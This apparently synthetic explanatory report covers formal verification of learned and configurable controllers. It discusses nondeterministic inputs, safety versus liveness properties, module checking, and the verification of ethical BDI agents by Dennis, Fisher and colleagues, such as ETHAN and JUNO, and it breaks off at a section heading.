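# Formal verification of learned controllers whose behaviour depends on externally configured inputs

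## What is a learned controller with configured inputs, and what would it mean to verify one?

A controller is the component of a system that reads the system's state and chooses the next action. Thermostats and autopilots are examples. Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation its formal description allows, whereas testing covers only the situations someone tried. Verification is easiest when a person wrote every rule the controller follows. Many newer controllers learn some of their behaviour from data instead, and users, owners or regulators give them rules, limits or preferences while they run. A proof about such a controller has to account for both the learned behaviour and whatever inputs are supplied later.

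### The closed loop

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart home that can turn on the lights, switch on a games console to keep children quiet, or evacuate the building in a fire. Its residents may revise its values, for instance when their attitude to screen time changes. Engineers call the physical or software process that a controller acts on the *plant*. Here, the plant is the rooms, the lamps and the people. When the sensors detect that a room is dark, the controller turns on a lamp. This changes the sensor readings, and the controller chooses again based on the new ones. The controller and plant running together, each reacting to the other, form a *closed loop*.

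In that smart home people wrote the utilities (numbers that say how good or bad each outcome is) by hand. Suppose instead that the house learns them from data. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, call designs of this kind hybrid: data supply the utilities, and explicit rules then use them to pick an action. Three things now determine what the house does, and one formula holds them:

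u = π(x, c; θ)

Here u is the action, π is the controller as a mathematical function, x is the sensed state, c is the configured input and θ (theta) is the set of learned parameters. The plant produces x, and the sensors report a new value at every step. Residents, an installer or a landlord choose c, usually after the house is in service, and can change it at any time. The developer sets θ by training the controller before delivery. θ then stays fixed unless the house keeps learning, in which case each update, strictly speaking, makes a new controller.

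The distinction between c and θ can be unclear. A preference inferred from a resident's habits looks like a setting but came from training. For a proof, the important question is whether anyone knows its value when the proof is made. The form of θ also matters, though the formula doesn't show it. A person can inspect a list of a dozen utilities but can't usefully inspect the weights of a neural network. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) makes the same distinction between symbolic components, built from explicit statements and rules, and components such as neural networks, whose decisions are much harder to inspect and therefore to verify.

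The plant must also be described, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a typical description for a plant under a neural-network controller. It lists the possible initial states, the equations that update the state at each time step, the possible disturbances, a number of steps T, a set of goal states, and the set of unsafe states at each step. The reach property requires every trajectory to arrive in the goal set, and the avoid property requires every trajectory to stay out of the unsafe states, for all permitted initial states and disturbances. The controller in this definition is a function of the state alone. π becomes such a function once c and θ are fixed, so each configuration c gives a different controller and therefore a different loop.

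A result about the controller alone is much weaker than a result about the closed loop, which includes the system being controlled. For example, one might prove that a heating controller never calls for more than three kilowatts, whatever the sensors read, and still not know whether the bedroom overheats after ten hours. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, makes the general point that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

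### Three claims about safety

Let "safe" mean that every run of the closed loop meets the stated requirement. People who say that a learned, configurable controller is safe could mean any of these:

- The one-configuration claim: the loop is safe for this θ and this c.
- The all-configurations claim: the loop is safe for this θ and every c.
- The all-parameters claim: the loop is safe for every θ and every c.

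A toy version of the smart home shows how much they differ. Suppose the home's controller orders an evacuation after a fire alarm exactly when θ, its learned weight on the residents' safety, is greater than c, the penalty for leaving the house, which residents set on a slider from 0 to 10. The requirement is that an evacuation order follows every alarm at the next step.

In one of their hand-written examples, Dennis and colleagues gave safety a utility of 50. With θ = 50, the house orders an evacuation when the slider is at 1, so the one-configuration claim holds there. The all-configurations claim also holds, because the slider's maximum is 10, which is less than 50. A second house of the same design might train badly and end up with θ = 5. It would still order an evacuation with the slider at 1, but at 7 it would give no order, and the residents would stay in a burning building. The one-configuration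 claim would then be true at 1, but the all-configurations claim would be false. Because the design permits θ = 5, the all-parameters claim is false for the design as a whole.

A property that holds for every θ also holds for the θ in a particular house, and one that holds for every c also holds for today's setting. The converse does not hold, and the second house is a counterexample.

The all-parameters claim fails if even one θ and one c together lead to a violation. In the toy case, θ = 5 and c = 7 are enough. The house with θ = 50 is still as safe as it was. But a verification tool that searches over every θ will report a violation with a step-by-step trace, and that report is easy to mistake for the discovery of a defect in the product. It shows only that some controller in the family is unsafe, and that controller may be one that no training run would ever produce. If the learned part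 is a neural network with its weights left free, some choice of weights will give the wrong action at the critical moment, so the claim will nearly always fail unless something outside the network blocks that action.

Success would let a developer retrain at will without a new proof. Intermediate results are also useful. In the toy house, every θ above 10 is safe for every slider position, so a developer needs to check only that inequality after each training run. *Vancomycert* describes a more developed version of this idea called VerSAILLE, in which any network that satisfies a certain specification inherits a safety guarantee with no time limit. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on airborne collision avoidance.

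"Every c" can mean every configuration held constant for the whole run, or every sequence of configurations that people might switch between during it. The second meaning is stronger. Suppose a house guides people out with lit signs that point to either the front door or the back door, depending on a setting. Each setting works, but if the setting flips every few seconds, people walk up and down the hallway. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a similar problem in a satellite controller. If a request to move to a new position arrived while the satellite was still recovering from a broken fuel line, the software could try to reach two locations at once. A failed attempt to prove the controller correct revealed the bug.

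### Safety and liveness

So far we have used "requirement" loosely. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined it exactly in *Defining Liveness*, where they call it a property. They treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

A *safety property* requires that a bad event never happens. Formally, any execution that violates the property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it. A *liveness property* requires that a good event eventually happens. Formally, every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. A safety violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment, but a liveness violation does not, because the good event could always still happen later.

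Everyday usage does not always follow this distinction between safety and liveness. Dennis and colleagues state their evacuation requirement as "always, if the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate". By Alpern and Schneider's definition this is a liveness property, because an execution that has gone an hour without an attempt can still satisfy it later. Dennis and colleagues call it a simple safety property, and it does concern people's safety. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property in the technical sense. The toy house's requirement, "An evacuation order follows within one step", is one because it has been either met or violated one step after the alarm. By the same reasoning, the reach property in *Closing the Loop* is also a safety property, since it has a fixed horizon, even though it is described in terms of goals.

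*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) showed formally that safety and liveness properties need different proofs. Safety calls for an invariance argument, which identifies a condition that holds at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that excludes the bad event. Liveness calls for a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of people still inside during an evacuation. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two methods together cover every property expressible in this framework.

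Safety alone is also easy to achieve. The software newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, because it never does anything bad. This assumes that the bad event is something the system does. A smart home that does nothing would violate a requirement to act by a deadline. If a method makes a controller safe by forbidding actions, we also need to know what the controller can still get done.

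### Proofs and tests

There are two main ways to carry out a proof. *Deductive proof* derives the requirement from a logical description of the system using rules of inference, by hand or with a proof assistant. For the house with θ = 50, the description includes 0 ≤ c ≤ 10, so θ > c and the order goes out. This argument covers all of the slider's infinitely many positions.

*Model checking* uses search instead of derivation. The field was founded independently in the United States and France in 1981, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recount in *Model Checking*. The method takes an abstract model of a system and a formula in temporal logic, a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually", and determines whether the model satisfies the formula. If it does not, the checker returns a *counterexample*, an execution that violates the formula. If the toy house has an alarm that is on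 or off, people who are inside or outside, lights that are on or off, and a slider with eleven whole-number positions, it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 11 = 88 states. The checker starts with the permitted initial states and repeatedly adds any new states reachable in one step, until it finds a bad state or there are no new states to add. For a safety property the counterexample is a finite trace, but Tripakis (2019) notes in *Formal Specification* that a liveness violation needs an infinite one. In a finite model the checker can present an infinite trace as a path into a cycle that repeats forever without the good event.

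The search is automatic, but it becomes harder as the number of states grows. Adding twenty on/off preferences would multiply the 88 states by about a million, to roughly 92 million.

Both methods prove things about a description, and whoever writes the description decides how much of the world to include. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) deliberately leave most of it out. They prove that the controlling software never *believes* that something bad happens, given whatever information reaches it, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. They leave the rest to separate analysis of the control system. The requirement on the toy house is similarly limited. It concerns the order to evacuate, so the house still meets it when the smoke detector is dead and the kitchen is on fire.

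Testing runs the real system, or a simulation of it, and so catches faults that a description omits. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot's field trials in which a crude simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs. But testing cannot normally show that no bugs remain, as Dijkstra (1970) observed in *Notes on Structured Programming*. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception for systems with a finite set of possible inputs, since one can try them all.

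That exception rarely applies to controllers with configured inputs. Twenty on/off preferences allow 1,048,576 configurations. At one simulated minute each, running one fire drill per configuration takes about two years, and this covers only settings that stay constant throughout the drill. Adding one continuous slider makes the number of configurations infinite. Sampling also helps less than usual, because a failure rate measured on sampled configurations predicts the rate in real use only if residents choose settings roughly as the testers did, and nobody has data on residents' choices before deployment.

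Dennis and colleagues accept trial and error with each new configuration for settings such as lighting, but not where safety is involved, because an error could mean that the house fails to evacuate. Reading through the new settings is not enough either. Dennis and Fisher report a smart home that would not evacuate because turning on the lights, which people needed to see their way out, was assigned a cost of 1. They suggest that a system which learns its users' values could re-verify itself on the spot against standard scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with them. This would replace a single claim about all configurations with a separate claim about each one, limited to the scenarios on the list. A resident may also not find out that a setting is unacceptable until the system checks it.

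*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, holds that learned controllers in safety-critical settings need guarantees that empirical testing alone cannot give. The case is stronger when the configuration is supplied after deployment, because a test cannot run without a specific value for c. A proof can, since a deduction can treat c as a symbol and a model checker can let c take any value of its type, which is called an unconstrained nondeterministic choice.

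## How can a proof cover an input that nobody has fixed yet?

An unconstrained nondeterministic choice models the toy smart home with an instruction that means "c now has some value". The verifier must then prove the requirement for every run that could follow. The choice assigns no probabilities, so no value is treated as more likely than another.

In program verifiers, which prove properties of source code, the usual name for this instruction is *havoc*. In Boogie, a language that many of these verifiers use internally, `havoc x` assigns an arbitrary value to x, according to ETH Zurich's lecture slides *Boogie and Boogaloo*. The *Statements* chapter of the manual for the programming language Dafny describes the notation `a := *`, which assigns an arbitrary but type-correct value. In some model checkers, leaving a variable unassigned has the same effect. FBK, the research institute behind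 the model checker NuSMV, describes such a variable as "an unconstrained input to the system".

Hybrid programs, which combine a controller's discrete steps with differential equations for the plant, also use x := * to assign x an arbitrary value. A test can follow the assignment and discard the runs that fail it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses u := * followed by ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A) to let a train's commanded acceleration take any value from full braking to full power.

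Programmers sometimes read an unspecified value as zero. *Nondet & Havoc*, a documentation page from the verification tool company Certora, lists this as a common pitfall. The function `nondet()` can return any value, so code that relies on a fresh starting state needs an explicit statement that the state is fresh.

A verifier can try the values one by one only when there are few of them. For a slider with eleven positions, a model checker can branch eleven ways. For a continuous slider, the tool keeps c as a symbol and uses a solver to check whether any permitted c would break the requirement. In the toy house, which gives no evacuation order when θ ≤ c, the solver looks for a c between 0 and 10 that is at least θ. For θ = 5 it might return 7. For θ = 50 no such c exists, which proves that the requirement holds for every permitted c.

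### Why the proof applies to the real system

Take any run of the real system and write down the values c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on that the configured input had at each step. Start the model in the same state. If the model and the real system agree up to step i, the model is free to choose cᵢ next, because cᵢ belongs to the declared type. The rest of the step is the same in both, so they still agree at step i + 1. By induction the whole real run is also a run of the model. In symbols, where P is the set of executions that satisfy the requirement:

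Runs(real system) ⊆ Runs(model) ⊆ P

The induction proves the first inclusion, and the verifier proves the second. The argument works for both safety and liveness properties because P can be any set of executions. It requires that every value reaching the real controller belong to the declared type, and that the rest of the model include everything the controller and plant can do. It does not depend on who picks the values or whether they pick sensibly.

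The general theory comes from work on *open systems*, whose behaviour depends on their environment, unlike *closed systems*, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, define a *maximal environment* that permits every external choice. Any other environment permits only some of those choices, so a requirement that all runs must meet needs only one check, against the maximal environment, which ordinary model checking can do.

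This check is also exact for requirements that each run must meet on its own, such as "no alarm goes unanswered". Each run with the maximal environment is also a run with some particular environment, one that supplies the same inputs in the same order without observing the system. Kupferman and Vardi also consider environments that cannot observe everything, such as the customers of a sandwich machine who can't see whether the ham is fresh. This restriction makes no difference for requirements on individual runs, because a resident who changes the settings at random can enter the same sequence as a saboteur who has read the source code.

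A train model that Feng and colleagues use shows what such a proof looks like when the configured input is a real number. A network scheduler assigns the train a point e that it must not pass. The train has position x and speed v, and brakes at rate B. At least once every T seconds the controller decides either to brake or, if a test allows it, to accelerate at rate A. The requirement is x ≤ e, and nobody gives e a number. The proof rests on an invariant:

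x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

The second term is the train's braking distance, so the inequality means that the train can still stop in time. While the train brakes, x grows at rate v and the braking distance shrinks at rate v, so the left-hand side stays constant. Before accelerating, the controller tests whether the inequality would still hold after T seconds of acceleration. The invariant therefore holds under either decision, and it implies x ≤ e because a braking distance is never negative. One proof covers every e that satisfies the inequality at the start.

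### One value for the whole run, or a new one at each step

The train model keeps e constant once the train is moving. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 200 metres to stop. With e 500 metres ahead, the train is safe. If the scheduler now moves e to 100 metres ahead, the train will overrun it. The proof is still correct, because it covers only values of e that stay constant. To cover a moving e, the modeller would have to put e := * inside the control loop, and the proof would then need a constraint that each new stopping point leaves room to brake.

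The difference appears even in a controller with no physics and no memory. Suppose it receives requests for units of power, grants a request of size s if s ≤ c, and refuses it otherwise. Consider the claim "after refusing a request of size 5, it never grants one of size 6".

If c keeps one value throughout the run, the claim is true for every c, because refusing size 5 means 5 > c, and so 6 > c. If c may change between steps, two steps can break the claim. With c = 4, the controller refuses size 5. Someone then raises c to 6, and the controller grants size 6. The controller has no bug, since each decision was right for the limit in force at the time. The claim failed because it depended on what the person setting the limit did.

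A proof for changing values also covers constant ones, but not the other way round. With eleven possible limits and ten steps, there are about 26 billion possible sequences, of which only 11 are constant. Claims that compare each action with the current setting usually still hold when the setting can change. For example, "The controller never grants a request larger than the current limit" is true in both models. Claims that link decisions made at different moments are more likely to fail.

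Verification tools provide both kinds of choice. In nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV, a *frozen variable* may start with any value of its type and then keeps it, while an *input variable* labels each transition and so can differ from one step to the next (FBK, *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual*, 2019). nuXmv also has functions with no fixed definition, whose values stay the same from the initial state on. These suit a configuration that is a whole table, such as a utility for every outcome. In CIVL, a verifier for parallel programs, declaring a variable as `$input` gives it an arbitrary value when the program starts.

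It is easy to use the constant version by accident. ManKier's *goto-instrument* manual page, which documents a tool that modifies C programs before verification, gives an example in which a program reads a temperature sensor and checks that the value is in range, then reads the sensor again and converts the new value to Celsius. The second reading may be out of range, so the program has a bug. Verification still succeeds if the tool treats the sensor as an ordinary variable, because both reads then return the same number. Making every read a fresh nondeterministic choice lets verification find the bug. A smart home that reads a setting once to check it and again to act on it would have the same bug, and a model in which settings change only between control steps would miss it.

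The right version depends on when people can change the configuration. A limit that an installer sets before the system starts can be a single choice. But if the installer can change it at a restart, and the controller's record of past refusals survives the restart, then the proof must treat the time before and after the restart as one run in which the limit can change. Sliders, phone apps and anything a landlord can adjust remotely need a new choice at every step, and a preference attached to each request needs a new choice with each request. For settings that can change only while the system is idle, a free choice at every step is sound but also allows changes that can't happen. When the modeller doesn't know when a setting can change, the changing version is safer, though it produces more false alarms.

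### Claims that a free choice cannot support

So far, every requirement has been one that all runs must meet. If all runs of the model meet it, the real system is certain to meet it too, however likely each configuration is. If some run fails, we can't tell from the model how often that will happen. The toy house with θ = 5 fails at slider positions 5 to 10, which are six of the eleven whole-number positions, or about 55%. The share of such houses that are dangerous could be much lower, since nearly all residents might leave the slider at 1. A requirement like "fewer than one house in a thousand fails to evacuate" needs a probability distribution over settings, which the free choice deliberately omits.

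Claims that some good run *exists* go wrong in a more misleading way, because the verifier can report success even when the claim is false for a particular fixed input. Such claims can be stated in branching-time temporal logics, the best known of which is CTL. One example is "It is always possible to turn on the games console." If the screen-time penalty is left free, this claim is true in the model, because a low enough penalty permits the console. But in a home where the parents have fixed the penalty at its maximum, there may be no run that turns it on.

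Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking* illustrates the problem with two drinks machines. Both boil water and then serve tea or coffee, but one makes the choice internally and the other lets the customer choose. The two machines have the same tree of possible executions, yet "it is always possible that the machine eventually serves tea" is true only of the one that chooses internally. If every customer wants coffee, the other machine will never serve tea. The model checkers of the time did not distinguish internal choices from external ones, so they returned "yes" for both.

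The alternative, *module checking*, separates states where the system moves from states where the environment moves. The formula must hold in every tree produced by removing some of the environment's options while leaving at least one at each choice. Each tree corresponds to a possible environment, such as a line of customers with particular tastes.

To answer the tea question, the computation starts with the set of states where the machine serves tea and works backwards. It adds a system state if at least one of its successors is already in the set, but adds an environment state only if all its successors are. The claim is true if the final set contains every state the machine can reach. One successor of the customer's choice is coffee, which leads back only to boiling water and the same choice again. The choice therefore never enters the set, and the correct answer is no.

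Possibility claims of the simple form "always possible" take linear time to check when the environment sees all of the system's variables, but other possibility claims can take longer. Kupferman and Vardi prove that module checking for CTL in general is complete for exponential time, whereas ordinary CTL model checking takes linear time. The exponential growth comes from the length of the formula, and for a fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the system. They also show that the time becomes exponential in the size of the system as well if the environment can't see some of its variables, and they call checking in that case "rather intractable".

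Later work treats module checking more explicitly as a game between the system and its environment. Godefroid's *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* applies it to systems that are only described abstractly, with questions such as whether a malicious agent has a winning strategy. Jamroga and Murano's *Module Checking of Strategic Ability* extends it beyond CTL to claims about strategic ability.

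Secrecy requirements can fail for the same reason as possibility claims. A common way to state that an observer learns nothing about a secret is to require that every run has a matching run with a different secret that looks the same from outside. Suppose a smart home's porch light shows whether anyone is in, and a setting c can invert it to confuse burglars. Let h be 1 when someone is home and 0 otherwise, and let the light be on exactly when h and c differ. If c is free, the requirement holds in the model, because flipping both h and c gives a matching run in which the light looks the same. In a house where c stays at 0, as a burglar might guess, the light is on exactly when someone is home. The requirement fails there because the matching run needs c = 1.

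Some secrecy requirements avoid this difficulty. If the requirement is that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, a proof for the model carries over to the real system, because any pair of real runs is also a pair of model runs. This requirement tends to be hard to prove, though, since a free choice in the model can make the outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the secret.

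### Violations that cannot happen

The model is an over-approximation. It allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more, so a violation in the model may be a *spurious counterexample*, one that the real system can't produce. For the toy house with θ = 5 and a declared slider range of 0 to 10, the verifier reports a violation at c = 7. If residents can only set c through a phone app that offers 0, 1, 2 and 3, they can't cause that violation, and the house is safe at every setting the app offers.

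Somebody has to read the values of c from the trace and check whether anyone could supply them in that order. If so, they can replay the sequence on the real controller. If not, they need to add a constraint to the model that excludes the sequence.

This work grows with the number of inputs a model leaves free. Dennis and colleagues, in their 2018 work on what controllers believe, first determine which perceptions the controlling program can receive, then have the model checker explore every combination of them. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give 1,024 combinations at every step, and some may be physically impossible, such as a robot perceiving that it is both at the door and in the cellar. They acknowledge that this makes the state space large, but it requires no theory of how the real world behaves. They later add hypotheses about which patterns of perception can occur, as explicit logical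 statements.

Freely chosen inputs cause the most trouble for liveness proofs. At every step the checker may pick a value that postpones the good event, so it is easy to build an infinite run in which the event never happens. For example, the claim that the power controller eventually grants any request that someone keeps resubmitting fails because c can stay at 0 forever. Even if we require c to be at least 6 half the time, the claim fails for a request of size 6, because c can drop to 0 each time the request arrives and recover afterwards. Likewise, a model of the smart home's exit signs allows the setting to flip every time someone is one step from the door, forever. Real residents would eventually stop changing the setting, but nothing in the model requires this.

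Probabilities would often be enough to prove that an event eventually happens. A door motor with a fixed, nonzero chance of working on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts, will eventually open the door with probability 1, but a nondeterministic motor can fail every time. The usual substitute for probabilities is a *fairness constraint*. One common kind, as FBK defines it, restricts the check to runs where a stated condition is true infinitely often.

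Some liveness claims hold without any assumption about the limits. If the controller answers one request per step in order of arrival, then "every request eventually gets an answer, whether a grant or a refusal" is true for every sequence of limits, because the number of requests ahead in the queue falls at each step whatever the value of c.

### "Any value" means any value of the declared interface

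The proof is sound only if every real input belongs to the declared type. If a slider is declared as 0 to 10, the proof does not cover −1, 11, or the blank value that a faulty app might send. The controller can enforce this condition by rejecting anything outside the range before using it, provided that the model includes what the controller does after a rejection.

Limits of this kind can be hard to spot. Certora describes a list type, used in verification, whose capacity the programmer fixes in advance. An "arbitrary" list with a capacity of 16 therefore has at most 16 elements. If the elements are household rules, the proof covers every set of up to 16 rules but no longer applies once a family adds a seventeenth.

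Leaving an input channel out of the model is worse than giving an input too narrow a range. In the definition that Kupferman and Vardi use, a system has input variables, outputs that the environment can read, and hidden variables. The environment acts only by supplying inputs, so even the maximal environment can vary only the listed input variables. If the real house also accepts voice commands but the model has only the slider, the proof doesn't cover a house that receives voice commands. It also doesn't cover a technician resetting the controller's memory through a maintenance port, since that changes a hidden variable directly. Leaving out one of the controller's own actions creates a similar gap. If the controller can lock the doors but the model has no such action, no run of the model will show people trapped behind them.

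This is why *Verifying autonomous systems* describes the controller's inputs and outputs before any model checking in what it calls an unrestricted environment. Reading them off the controller's program, as Dennis and colleagues do for perceptions, is safer than copying them from a design document, because the program may accept inputs that the document omits. It still won't reveal someone who edits the program's memory directly.

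Extra runs in a model cause false alarms, which an engineer will investigate. Leaving a channel out of the model removes real runs, perhaps including the dangerous ones, and the verifier then reports success with no trace to examine.

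## What has been proved about agents whose rules change at run time?

The most direct attempts to verify controllers under changing rules come from Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators. Their early proofs let a controller's perceptions take any value. Later proofs also allowed for changes in the circumstances that determine which ethical rules are in force. People wrote all of these rules, and none of the verified programs had learned its utilities from data.

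### Running the real program

The controllers are *BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents*. A belief is a statement the program stores, such as "thruster x is broken", and it can be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is pursuing. The programmer writes plans for reaching goals. Each plan has a guard, a condition on the stored beliefs that must be true before the program can use the plan.

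Fisher, Dennis and Webster outlined the verification method in 2013, and Dennis and colleagues give the details in their work on what controllers believe. They use AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker that runs the agent's own code instead of a simplified model of it. AJPF executes the code on a special Java virtual machine, which records each point where the run could have gone differently and returns there to try the alternatives. AJPF is part of the MCAPL toolkit, which also helps programmers build interpreters for BDI languages.

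Whenever the agent requests its perceptions, a small program standing in for the outside world generates them at random. The model checker AJPF treats each call to the random number generator as an unconstrained nondeterministic choice and explores every outcome. The researchers assumed that their satellite controller's reasoning takes no time, so perceptions could change only when the agent acted. Their proof therefore doesn't cover perceptions that change while the agent is reasoning.

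In the first of the three scenarios, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. Each time it checks its sensors, it either sees a human or doesn't. AJPF proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. It also proved that a robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe it has visited every square.

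Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions to conclude that the robot really finds the person: the sensors report a human exactly when one is in the robot's square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the human stays still. An automatic theorem prover then derived the conclusion. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the human might keep missing each other. All three assumptions are visible in the theorem, whereas they could be hard to find in the code of a detailed simulation of the world.

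### Satellites and run times

The second scenario used satellite software that its developers had not designed for verification. An intermediate layer turned continuous sensor readings into discrete beliefs, so the researchers could read the possible inputs from that layer's code.

The first check was on a satellite whose thrusters never fail. It showed that if planning and movement succeed, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position in the middle of a line. This check took 10 seconds on a dual-core laptop and covered 33 states. The second check let any of the three thrusters break, and showed that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding position or that a thruster is broken. It took 1 hour 18 minutes and covered 16,609 states.

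A stronger claim, that the satellite reaches its position despite repairable failures, was too large to check when all three thrusters could break. The researchers let only one break, and the check finished in about seven minutes. In practice, then, "every combination of perceptions" meant every combination of the perceptions they had selected, which they list beside each result.

The checks exposed gaps that simulation and hardware tests had missed. In one, the satellite received a report of another broken thruster after it had already aborted a manoeuvre. In another, a thruster reported a fault again after the satellite had repaired it. The researchers added plans for both cases.

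### A driver who brakes and accelerates at once

The third scenario involves a cruise-control agent. Other researchers had already proved that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate freely only when the distance ahead is safe according to a formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also pursues goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together the two results rule out collisions, provided that the belief about distance is correct and the car responds as the earlier proof assumes.

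The speed limit is a configured input here, but the agent receives only a yes-or-no belief about whether the car is at the limit, not the limit's numerical value. The proof therefore holds for any speed limit, including one that changes during the journey.

The agent has three other inputs: whether the distance is safe, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. The four yes-or-no inputs give 16 combinations, and in four of them the driver is braking and accelerating at once. In those cases the agent brakes, because the plan that responds to the accelerator has a guard requiring that the driver is not braking.

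Dennis and colleagues say it is debatable whether such combinations are over-approximation, since a faulty sensor could report both. A driver with a foot on each pedal could also produce them. It seems right to keep them in this case, but each extra input enlarges the search. The researchers say the slowness of their tools is the most urgent problem.

### Ethical policies and a robot governor

In those scenarios nobody outside the agent could replace its rules. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, came closer to allowing this with ETHAN, an agent that follows a given ethical policy. Its test cases involve unmanned aircraft. ETHAN treats normal operation as already acceptable and applies ethical reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. A planner then proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it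 would violate.

An ethical policy is specific to a context and consists of a finite set of principles and an ordering that ranks how bad it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. The main result, as summarised by Dennis and Fisher (2018) in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, is that ETHAN chooses a plan that violates a principle only when all the other available plans are worse. This depends on the planner's labels, so if the planner overlooks people in a field, ETHAN may land there.

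In one test, an aircraft had to make an emergency landing in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines or in a field containing people. The policy ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft uses the road only when no empty field is available. Landing on the road and landing in the field with power lines both count as damage to property, so the policy ranks them equally.

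This test varied the available plans but not the policy. Dennis and colleagues later pointed out that ETHAN relies on some external agent to supply the ranking for each context, and that how this happens is left unexplained.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified a *governor*, a separate component that reviews a robot's possible actions on ethical grounds, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. In their experiment, a person may be walking towards danger. A planner generates points where the robot could intercept the person, a simulator predicts the outcomes, and the governor picks a task. It applies Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and self-protection third. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and don't recommend them as a real code of ethics.

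The proof leaves out the planner and the simulator and covers every possible set of comparisons between two or three tasks that the governor could receive. Under each of the three laws, either task in a pair can be better, or the two can be equal, so two tasks give 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations if every comparison varies independently.

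Most of those combinations would be impossible in practice. Under one law, three tasks have 27 patterns of comparison, but only 13 are consistent rankings. The others include loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bremner and colleagues argue in supplementary material that ordinary facts about distance prevent real comparisons from forming such loops.

The model checker proved that whenever the governor picks a task that violates the third law, every alternative violates the first or the second. This holds whatever the simulator predicts, so the proof would still apply if the developers replaced the simulator with a learned predictor that supplies the same kind of comparisons. If the predictions are wrong, the robot could still fail to save anyone. Bremner and colleagues accept that, in an unpredictable world, they can show that an agent acts for the right reasons but not that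 it always does the right thing.

### JUNO: rules that depend on context

JUNO, the system behind the smart home described at the start of this report, provides the account of changing rules that ETHAN lacked. Dennis and colleagues built it in 2021 by embedding an existing ethical reasoner, HERA, in an agent that AJPF can check. HERA uses a model that lists the available actions, their consequences, the causal links between them, the utilities, and which people each action or consequence helps or harms.

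JUNO starts with a default model and a list of contexts. Each context is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The *guard formula* φ is a logical condition, such as "it is night and people are awake". The *update function* f changes the model when φ is true. It can add facts and goals, set new utilities, and change who benefits or suffers from what. For utilities, the rule is:

u′(v) = the context's value for v, if it gives one; otherwise the default u(v)

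In one example, the default utilities are 50 for being safe, 10 for being able to see and −1 for using electricity. The night context sets the utility of seeing to 0 and of being awake to −1. It sets no utility for safety, which stays at 50.

Several contexts can apply at once, for example when there is a fire at night. JUNO applies their updates one after another, so the result could depend on the order. A *consistency condition* prevents this by requiring that contexts whose guards can be true together give the same value to every utility they both set, and likewise match on who is helped or harmed. For example, a new context for visitors that set the utility of seeing to 10 would conflict with the night context, because visitors can come at night. JUNO has no method for resolving such conflicts, so the person writing the contexts has to do it.

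The agent then repeats this cycle:

1. It collects perceptions and stores them as beliefs.
2. It derives further beliefs from its inference rules.
3. It returns to the default model and applies the update function of every context whose guard is true.
4. HERA works out which actions are permissible, and the agent selects one of them. If there are none, it does nothing.
5. It carries out the action and removes any beliefs that the action has made obsolete.

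Because step 3 starts from the default model each time, a context leaves no trace in the utilities once its guard becomes false.

Dennis and colleagues tested two ethical theories in the smart home. The utilitarian agent permits only the actions whose consequences have the highest total utility. The Kantian agent forbids using anyone merely as a means to an end, which in HERA requires that anyone an action uses as a means also benefit from one of its goals. The utilitarian agent turns on the games console to quiet noisy children so that a parent can watch television. The Kantian agent does not, but it does turn on the console if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents.

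AJPF automatically proved that both agents meet the evacuation requirement quoted earlier: whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate.

The Kantian agent's response to a fire presumably depends on the utilities too. HERA's Kantian principle only rules actions out, and on a quiet evening it gives no reason to turn on the lights rather than evacuate the house. For testing, the researchers let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the remaining actions.

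Free choices often cause liveness properties such as this requirement to fail. They do not here, because the agent perceives the fire, updates its model and acts within a single reasoning cycle, and the contexts cannot change during that cycle.

### What varied in the proof

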